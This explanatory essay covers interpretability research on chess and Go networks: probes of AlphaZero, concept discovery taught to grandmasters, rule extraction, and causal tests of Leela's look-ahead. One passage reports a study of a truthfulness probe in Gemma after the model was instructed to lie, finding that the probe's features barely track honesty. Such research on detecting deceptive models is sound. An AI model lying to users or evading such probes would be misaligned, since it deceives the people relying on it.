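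On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Rachel Thomas, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Plus Maths). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement historic but did not award the prize. The institute explains in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the path to "rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

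### Why some proofs are easier to digest

| Result | What the machine contributed | What people produced afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | A check of well over a thousand configurations | In 1997, a version with 633 configurations that still needed a computer |
| Robbins problem, 1996 | A short chain of equations | Readable versions within a few years |
| Pythagorean triples, 2016 | A 200-terabyte proof | A readable last step, but no readable proof of the rest |
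| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 2026 | A paper and Lean code | Simpler proofs within days and an 18-page one within about a month |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 17 million lines of Lean | A far shorter Lean proof within five days and a guide with gaps |

The way a machine found a proof does not explain these differences. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, class both the Robbins proof and the Pythagorean triples proof as brute-force search, but people have rewritten only the Robbins proof. A proof's initial length is a better guide, though it can also mislead, as it did with the Riemann proof, which was later shortened.

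It seems to matter more whether a theorem allows a cruder argument. An algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis if the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than n, so O'Donnell and Kintali could accept a slower algorithm to get a simpler proof. The theorem about Pythagorean triples doesn't allow this, because colouring first becomes impossible at exactly 7,825 and a proof has to depend on details of particular numbers. There may be no general reason why colouring fails at that point, only a very large number of cases that happen to fail.

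The Riemann hypothesis is as exact as the theorem about triples, but it doesn't depend on accidents of particular numbers in the same way, and its proof seems to consist of theory rather than a list of cases. People therefore have a better chance of understanding it. Reading the proof is slow because it requires so much background. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, and few people know all of it. Readers also had to reconstruct the argument from code, whereas the Exponential Time refutation came with a paper from the start, and they have had only two weeks so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

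## Which concepts have been recovered from game-playing networks

For a single chess position, one layer of AlphaZero's neural network produces 16,384 activations, none of which is labelled with what it represents. Researchers have tried to interpret such activations by looking for *recovered concepts*, which are patterns in a network's internal activity that people can name, use or learn from.

### How a probe works

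The usual tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to read one property of a position from a network's activations. Take the property "the player to move is in check". Researchers collect many positions and have an ordinary chess program label each one "check" or "no check". They run the positions through the network, record the activations of one layer, and fit a formula that predicts the label:

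probe output = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b).

The z's are the activations, the w's and b are numbers the researchers fit, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Fitting these numbers does not change the network. Suppose a layer has three activations, the fitted weights are 0, 2 and 0, and b is -1. If the second activation is 1.1, the sum is 1.2 and σ turns it into 0.77, so the probe predicts "check". The researchers then measure how often the probe is right on positions they did not use for fitting.

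For a property with a range of values, such as a score in pawns, they leave out σ and measure success by r². An r² of 1 means every prediction is perfect, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. At an r² of 0.75, the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of the scores.

A powerful enough probe could work out whether a king is in check from the raw position alone, so its high score would show nothing about the network. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) guarded against this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by using only weak probes, which were weighted sums with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero.

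They also trained the same kind of probe under three control conditions: on the raw board, on an untrained network with random weights, and with random numbers in place of the concept. If a probe does well on a trained layer and badly on all three controls, training has made the concept easier to read without adding any information about the position.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good test because it was trained without human games, so any human concept in its network must have come from chess itself. McGrath and colleagues used the scoring terms from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation as labels, including mobility, king safety and threats, though AlphaZero had learned without that evaluation. They also wrote 116 further concepts, such as forks and pins.

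Many of the concepts were present in AlphaZero's network. McGrath and colleagues (2021), in a longer preprint of the same study, report that a probe could predict Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards. A probe could barely predict this score during the first 16,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps. Many other concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, about when the network settled on standard opening moves.

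Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, examined games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it reliably estimated what the pieces are worth, and that the version from step 64,000 was better at evaluating attacks on the king. The probes and a separate analysis of the network's estimates gave much the same order, with material first and king safety later.

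Some readable concepts involved looking ahead. Probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and their accuracy rose in each successive part of the network. In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, it rated White much higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's scoring terms can leave out such a capture because its search plays exchanges out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the next capture.

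Probes did poorly on several concepts involving pawns, including the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be partly due to the method, since information about pawns is spread over many squares and the penalty favours probes that use few activations. Stockfish's terms for threats and material were easiest to read in early layers and much harder in later ones. The network might discard this information after using it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up.

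Most of the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. To examine the rest without a list of human concepts, McGrath and colleagues broke the activations down into recurring patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

They also tried to go from concepts to AlphaZero's estimate of the result, using a formula of the form

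estimate ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b),

where each c is a readable quantity and tanh keeps the answer between -1 (a loss) and 1 (a win). When the c's were differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights came close to the values that beginners learn. Of everything recovered from AlphaZero, this is the most like a handcrafted evaluation. But it gives the same estimate to every position with the same pieces, so it can't explain why AlphaZero likes one of them and dislikes another.

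Some of AlphaZero's preferences may have no chess reason to recover. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting weights and compared its choices in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. In two of the runs, the network gave about 90 percent probability to a knight move that begins the Berlin defence. In the other two, it gave between 85 and 90 percent to a pawn move, a6. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. A correct explanation of why one of these networks prefers the Berlin would have to mention its random starting weights.

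### Stockfish, Go and Hex

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed Stockfish's network instead. They also compared its scores with those of the old handcrafted rules, as Andrea Manzo wanted students to do, and explained some of the main differences. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), reports that how well probes detect a concept is only moderately correlated with how important the concept is, so finding a concept does not show that it matters much.

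Go has no old handcrafted evaluation whose terms could serve as concept labels, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their labels from people's comments on 10,000 games. Their probes predicted from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would mention a term such as "atari" or "ko" (a fight in which the players could recapture the same point forever if the rules allowed it). This worked for a network trained to imitate people and for one trained by reinforcement learning, and the terms were easiest to predict from the later layers of both.

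Labels from comments measure something slightly different from labels computed by a program. A commentator may leave out an atari because it is too obvious, so a probe trained on comments learns partly what people find worth mentioning. Such a probe may help produce commentary, but it is less useful for establishing that the network counts liberties correctly.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that human chess concepts were harder to recover from the deeper layers of a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Probes on its early layers detected concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy. In deeper layers, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent, not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The probes also detected fewer concepts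 in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, and the network played worse. Some of what looked like a general concept of an outpost may therefore have been familiarity with positions from ordinary openings.

All these probes examine a network without the search it normally runs with. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They found that AlphaZero's search discovered concepts before its network learned to encode them, so a probe of the network can miss a concept that already affects play.

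### Searching for concepts without a human name

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They began with its search, which produces a chosen line of play and many rejected ones. They reasoned that if AlphaZero chose a line because of some concept, that concept should be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the rejected ones.

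They represent a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer. To measure how strongly the concept is present in a position, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products, written v · z. They then solve

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a rejected one. Minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero. The problem is convex, which means that a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that only looks best among its neighbours.

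A layer with three activations and lines of two moves is enough for an example:

| Step | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 2) | (-1, 1, 1) |

The constraints as written allow v to be all zeros, so suppose the chosen line must score at least 1 more than the rejected line at each step. The first activation is higher in the chosen line at step 1 but lower at step 2. The second is the same in both lines at step 1. Only the third is higher in the chosen line at both steps, and the smallest v that meets the constraints is (0, 0, 1). The chosen line then scores 2 against 1 at step 1 and 3 against 2 at step 2.

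Schut and colleagues also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it one or more moves later, to put more constraints on v. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

A layer in a real network has thousands of activations, but a line of play supplies only a few constraints. Many vectors will satisfy those constraints, including some that fit a single position by chance. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a useful concept must therefore come from the filters that follow.

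The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable. Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which v separates the chosen line from a rejected one, and called them prototypes. Their student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. They trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

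The students who had seen prototypes improved much more than the control students. After 50 passes through a small set, they played the test positions as well as versions of AlphaZero trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 steps. But they also did better than the control students on random positions, so the prototypes were partly just good training material. Requiring that an early version could serve as a student removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

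The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They measured how accurately they could rebuild v from the main patterns of activity in each set. A concept passed if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts left after the first filter. At these rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would pass both filters.

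Here, a concept is "novel" if its vector fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits a collection of human games, as measured by AlphaZero's own network. An idea that grandmasters know well but seldom get to use could therefore count as novel. The clearest evidence that people lacked these concepts is that grandmasters usually failed to find the moves.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four current or former world champions. Each champion tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

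| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the players went from 13 solved out of 52 to 24 out of 51. (The paper reports a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Every player improved, which is encouraging, but nearly half of the extra solutions came from the first player, who had started with none.

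Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3, however evenly the gains were spread. The average would still be more than two standard errors above zero if the 13 concepts were independent, but that is doubtful because only four people solved all the puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

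The larger problem is that there was no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles. The student networks had one, and it showed that part of their improvement was not specific to the concept being taught. The grandmasters may have learned that AlphaZero's answer is often a quiet move that looks wrong, and looked for such moves when they were tested again. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but consider it less likely for players who search for non-obvious ideas all the time. A second group that studied the same number of randomly chosen AlphaZero solutions would have tested it.

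In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and only then retreated to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points by the usual count. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and White would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

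A player can check this explanation by setting up the position with and without the pawn move. But the explanation covers only one move, and the concept is whatever that puzzle shares with the others. In another puzzle for the same concept, White plays the queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the common idea as using the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. That description would fit much of grandmaster chess, and they concede that it isn't clear what makes these positions one concept. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward.

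The method produces no written description, so the grandmasters learned from examples, as chess students often do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on learning from machines, suggests testing whether people have learned a concept by showing them new positions and asking them to predict whether it is present. For AlphaZero, their predictions could be checked against v. Someone who passed could be said to know the concept. Finding more of AlphaZero's moves is less direct evidence, because a player might do so after learning something else.

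### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Professional Go players have been through a much larger experiment of this kind, without any vectors or filters. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the move KataGo would have chosen, and rated the decision higher when the gap was smaller.

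The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to depart from earlier games more often, and their new moves were better than before. Shin and colleagues suggest that Go programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The timing makes Go programs the most likely cause, but nobody randomly assigned professionals to use them, so other changes in training could have contributed. Scoring moves with KataGo also biases the measure. A player who memorises KataGo's moves will score well without understanding them, and the measure misses any mistake that KataGo also makes, such as failing to save a surrounded ring of stones.

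Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied the same period in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* and found that move quality improved most early in the game. Opening positions recur from game to game, so memorised answers help most there. Players may also have learned general ideas, but this pattern is what one would expect if they had learned many good moves and fewer of the reasons behind them.

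Once the professionals could run strong programs themselves, they could try out their own ideas, see how the win estimate changed and step through the refutation. People improved even though AlphaGo and its successors never stated a principle. Michie's strongest grade of machine learning requires the machine itself to teach people. Here the players did most of the teaching themselves, by testing ideas on a program that output only moves and numbers.

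Chess players have sometimes derived rules by studying a network's games. In *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan described AlphaZero's habit of advancing its rook's pawn against a king castled on that side. Once the pawn reaches h6, it restricts the king's movement. They found this without access to the network's activations. Any club player can understand the advice and try it, but it does not specify when advancing the pawn is a mistake.

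### From concepts to rules

A stricter test of recovery is whether a person could use the finding to work out the move. A probe for king safety fails this test because it needs the network's activations as input and returns a score rather than a move. A set of puzzles leaves the student to guess the rule. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (October 2026) tried to obtain explicit rules, written as short Python programs that return true or false for any position.

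The BinProp method finds rules that help explain an engine's moves without looking inside the engine. A language model proposes a rule, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", and a program tests it on 100,000 positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning and 100,000 that it evaluates as losing. That rule holds in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a rule if it holds at least slightly more often in winning positions and does not mostly repeat one it already has. To explain a move, BinProp picks rules that are generally useful and also distinguish positions that follow the engine's move from positions that follow a weaker one.

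In Press and Golubev's test, a rule must hold in new positions where the engine's move has kept its advantage. It must not hold in positions that follow the weaker move, or in positions where the player starts with the right move but goes wrong later. The rule's score is the lowest of its three success rates. "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the examples a model has seen, but it fails the test because the pawn is still on d6 after the player has gone wrong.

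In chess, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent when Press and Golubev asked it for rules directly, and 29.6 percent with BinProp, the best result for that game. In Go, the same model rose from 15.9 to 31.4 percent. These gains are large, but both final scores are below the roughly 35 percent that tossing a coin for every position would average. Coin tosses seldom get a whole group of positions wrong, but a real feature of the board often does, because the positions in a group resemble one another.

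Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that generates commentary from 21 probes of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. For a knight move in a 1980 game by Anatoly Karpov, its commentary cited the "centralized knight", an accurate description that would also fit many bad moves. BinProp's explanation combined material, king safety and attacking pressure. The probe-based commentary scored 5.1 percent across the test positions. This suggests that concepts read from inside a network can be less useful for explaining moves than rules fitted from outside.

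Fifteen titled chess players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same models gave without it. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 choices (95 percent confidence interval 48.5 to 70.9), so the study doesn't exclude an even split. Most of BinProp's rules restate familiar ideas, such as an extra pawn or a pair of bishops. A few are readable but strange, such as one that counts material only on the 16 central squares.

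Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a rule reproduces the engine's own reasoning. They did build something like an old-fashioned evaluation from the rules, by choosing ten, fitting a weight to each and adding up the weights of those that hold. Sets of rules with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often about which of two continuations was better. A person could check every term of such a sum, but it would be a new and much weaker program fitted to Stockfish's judgements, and it would not change how Stockfish chooses its moves.

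Researchers have so far recovered many familiar chess and Go concepts from these networks, and some examples that strong players could learn from, but not rules from which a person could work out the networks' moves. Part of what is missing seems to be knowledge of when each concept applies. Choosing the best rule for each position from all the rules eight language models had offered, with the answers already known, would raise the average chess score to 66 percent. Hindsight inflates that figure, but Press and Golubev take it as a sign that better selection would help. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero and grandmasters also differ in when they apply concepts. The ideas in their puzzles were mostly known already, but the players were surprised to see them used in positions where they had been trained to look for something else.

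## Whether recovered explanations name the real cause

In 2022, Stockfish printed terms such as king safety to explain a position. These terms made sense as chess but usually weren't the reason for the position's score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. For example, if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives sensible but false reasons, a judge may rely on the prediction because of them.

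People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how good it looks. If they already understood the system, they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program decided. For the same reason, the grandmasters' improvement after studying AlphaZero's puzzles doesn't show that the concepts in those puzzles caused AlphaZero's moves.

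### Information that a network holds but does not use

A successful probe shows that a property can be read from a network's activations, but the network may not use that property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The results were almost the same for networks trained on mixed tenses.

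Much of this information came from the ready-made numerical representations of words that the networks started with, which already reflected tense. When Ravichander and colleagues used random representations instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63 percent. A chess network could similarly carry information about a pawn from its input to its last layer without that information affecting the move.

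### Patching, ablation and steering

To find out whether a network uses an activation, researchers change it and see what happens to the output. Suppose a small network has two activations, both of which are 3 when the king is in danger and 1 when it is safe. The network's score for castling is twice the first activation, and the second has no effect. A probe can read the danger perfectly from either one, but interventions tell them apart:

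| What the researcher does while the king is in danger | First activation | Second activation | Score for castling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Ablates the second (sets it to 0) | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Ablates the first | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Patches the first (copies its value from a position with a safe king) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Steers the first (adds 1 to it) | 4 | 3 | 8 |

*Ablation* removes an activation's contribution, which can put the network in a state that no real position produces, such as the score of 0 in the table. A large effect may then only mean that the network has stopped working properly. *Activation patching* reduces this risk by replacing the activation with a value from a real input. *Steering* pushes activations in a chosen direction to see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Each method needs a control, such as an equally large change to randomly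 chosen activations.

Huang and Chang (2025) used patching in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* to show that probes can mislead in both directions. They studied a network that counts objects in pictures. In the last layers, probes could read the count from an object's activations with more than 90 percent accuracy, but patching those activations didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but copying one object's activations from a picture with two objects into a picture with only that object changed the answer from 1 to 2.

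*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Probes could read many properties of a puzzle from the network's activations, but removing the directions the probes used had about as much effect as removing random directions.

Sometimes a probe relies partly on what the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma, a Google language model they had instructed to give false answers. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into many patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Only about 12 percent of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which Gemma's answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers,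 depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped 1 percent.

The gap was smaller on statements that Tiwari and colleagues had not used to rank the features, at 12.2 percent for the shared features against 8.5 percent for the probe's own. Removing the shared features didn't make Gemma honest either. In one test, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so the features affected which word Gemma gave, not whether the answer was correct.

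### Leela looks ahead without searching

The best-known causal study of a chess network is *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It examines the part of Leela Chess Zero's network that assigns a probability to each move, without the search that Leela normally runs. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

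In one puzzle, White wins only by moving a knight to g6. A black pawn has to capture the knight, and then a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. A network might choose the knight move because it resembles sacrifices that worked in training, or because its calculation includes the later rook move. If the calculation includes the rook move, information on h4 should affect that choice.

Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each puzzle that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected a weaker network. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the one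 they had changed, had an average effect of 0.55, enough to cut 50 percent to 37 percent.

Jenner and colleagues also found part of the route this information takes. *Attention heads* pass information between squares, and each head has 4,096 weights that set how much each square receives from every square. In one head in layer 12, they set to zero the single weight that links the third move's landing square to the first move's. In more than 10 percent of the puzzles, this was enough to cut a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A probe could also predict the third move with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained network.

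These results are strong evidence that Leela represents and uses future moves, at least in the kind of position the researchers chose. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 percent of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't fully describe how Leela looks ahead.

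In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both sides' moves. The head in layer 12 was most important in puzzles where the opponent captures on the first move's square. Probes could read the opponent's replies from the network, but patching showed no clear direct effect of those replies on the chosen move. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal. An intervention that has no effect is therefore not conclusive evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

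### The forgotten puzzles

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found 8,648 puzzles where the winning line is present in Leela's activations but Leela doesn't play the winning move. An auditor who knew that Leela looks ahead and saw the winning line in its activations would naturally, but wrongly, predict that Leela would play the winning move in these puzzles.

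Researchers took the activations from each layer, skipped all later layers, and recorded which move the network would have chosen. In some puzzles, which they called "forgotten", the winning move ranked first in a middle or late layer but not in the final output. Almost half of these puzzles led to a forced checkmate. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of them, and in 68 percent the network chose a quiet move instead.

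Look-ahead had not broken down. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests and found the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. The network also has a separate output that estimates the game's result. In 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher for the position after the winning move than for the position after the network's preferred move.

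The researchers used similar selection rules to collect 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. Someone who predicted that the network would play the winning move in every puzzle of both collections would be wrong 27 percent of the time. The figure would be different in ordinary games, because these are puzzles that a weaker network fails to solve. But it shows how a correct account of one mechanism can lead to a wrong prediction when another mechanism affects the same output.

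To look for that other mechanism, Sandmann and colleagues measured which concepts each layer favoured, using the terms of Stockfish's old handcrafted evaluation. For each term they calculated

preference = Σ π(m) × Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m and Δc(m) is how much the move changes the term. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 30 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent has a preference of -14. A later layer that gives them 20 and 80 percent has a preference of +2. In Leela, the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

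Sandmann and colleagues then used ordinary games to find the direction in the network's activations that increases the preference for reducing threats, and steered layer 13 in the opposite direction. This raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, while steering in random directions helped far less. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting.

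This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures, but the 71.7 percent probably overstates how specific the cause is. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, checks or captures, so any push towards aggressive play should help. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their concepts merely marked such moves. This explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than it would predict. Steering also made the network fail 129 general puzzles it had solved without it, while solving 519 it had failed.

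### Breaking the whole network into features

Jenner and Sandmann tested for particular mechanisms. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to break down an entire Leela network without choosing the concepts in advance. In every layer, they trained one substitute for the attention heads and one for the rest of the calculation. Each substitute has 16,384 features but uses only 30 of them to describe any given square.

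Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the attention substitutes averaged 3.73 and the other features 4.15, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05. Such ratings measure plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. They suggest that people can name the features, but not that the names are right or that the features affect the network's choice of move.

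Lin and colleagues checked some of the feature names by writing a rule for each feature and testing it on many positions. *Precision* is the share of squares where the feature was active that fit the rule. *Recall* is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature was active.

| Rule for the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight stands here | 100% | 100% |
| The player's own pawn can capture a piece here | 97.0% | 86.6% |
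| An enemy rook covers this square along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The player's queen or rook can give check here | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The enemy queen threatens checkmate here on the next move | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple rules work well, but the rules about tactics are less reliable. The stated threat is absent about a third of the time when the last feature is active, and the feature is inactive nine times out of ten when the threat is present. Lin and colleagues think recall is often low because a feature covers only a special case of the rule and other features cover the rest. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the network has missed a threat just because a feature is inactive. The names can also be more specific than the tests. Lin and colleagues call the feature in the fourth row a "checkmate target", but its rule requires only a check.

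They then used features to explain a strange decision. In one position, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture on g7 35.8 percent. Such failures are rare, since the network solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

The explanation involves White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. The probability of the checkmate rose to 91.7 percent when Lin and colleagues removed the pawn from the board, and to 90.6 percent when they left it in place but ablated the feature that detects it. The ablation leaves little doubt that information about the g2 pawn was lowering that probability.

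Their account of why the pawn matters is less secure. They argue that the network overvalues defence, and that without the pawn feature it no longer treats White's queen as protected and so moves it. Ablating the pawn feature reduced a feature related to queen exchanges by 37 percent. But steering the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of checkmate by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 points from ablating the pawn feature. Most of the pawn feature's effect on the move is still unexplained.

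The features may miss some of the network's computation. The substitutes reproduce that computation only approximately, and Lin and colleagues report that the substitutes capture more than 60 percent of the variance in each layer's output. The interventions are still informative because the researchers made them in the original network, but the explanation would omit any mechanism that no feature captures.

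Explaining a choice also requires looking at the alternatives to the chosen move. Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7 percent of the combined set appeared in both lists. The features behind the pawn capture therefore do little to explain why the checkmate received a lower probability.

### The same move at another skill level

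An explanation may also depend on the settings researchers used to test the network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, a network designed to imitate human players. Maia-3 receives a skill rating along with the position, so Litman could make it play like a weaker or stronger player without changing its weights.

He ablated each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much this changed the network's score for a move, and calculated the average depth of the effect:

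average depth = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect.

If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and a head in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, the average depth, weighted by effect, is 2.75. If the second effect grows to 0.8, the average rises to about 3.7, even though the first head's effect hasn't changed.

Litman found something similar in Maia-3 by studying forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once, in positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by amounts ranging from 0.52 layers for rook and pawn forks to 0.88 for knight forks. An early head contributed about the same amount throughout. For knight forks, two deeper heads became four to eight times more influential and accounted for 30 percent of the total effect at the highest rating.

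The parts of the network that mattered most changed with the skill rating, even though the board, the weights and the chosen move stayed the same. An explanation tested at a rating of 700 could therefore miss much of what produces the same fork at 2500. Leela has no skill setting, so these results don't show that its mechanisms change in this way.

### The search around the network

Maia-3 plays directly from its network, but Leela normally uses the network to guide a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the complete engine on the forgotten puzzles and counted how often it played the solution's first move:

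| Maximum positions in the search | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first move | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |

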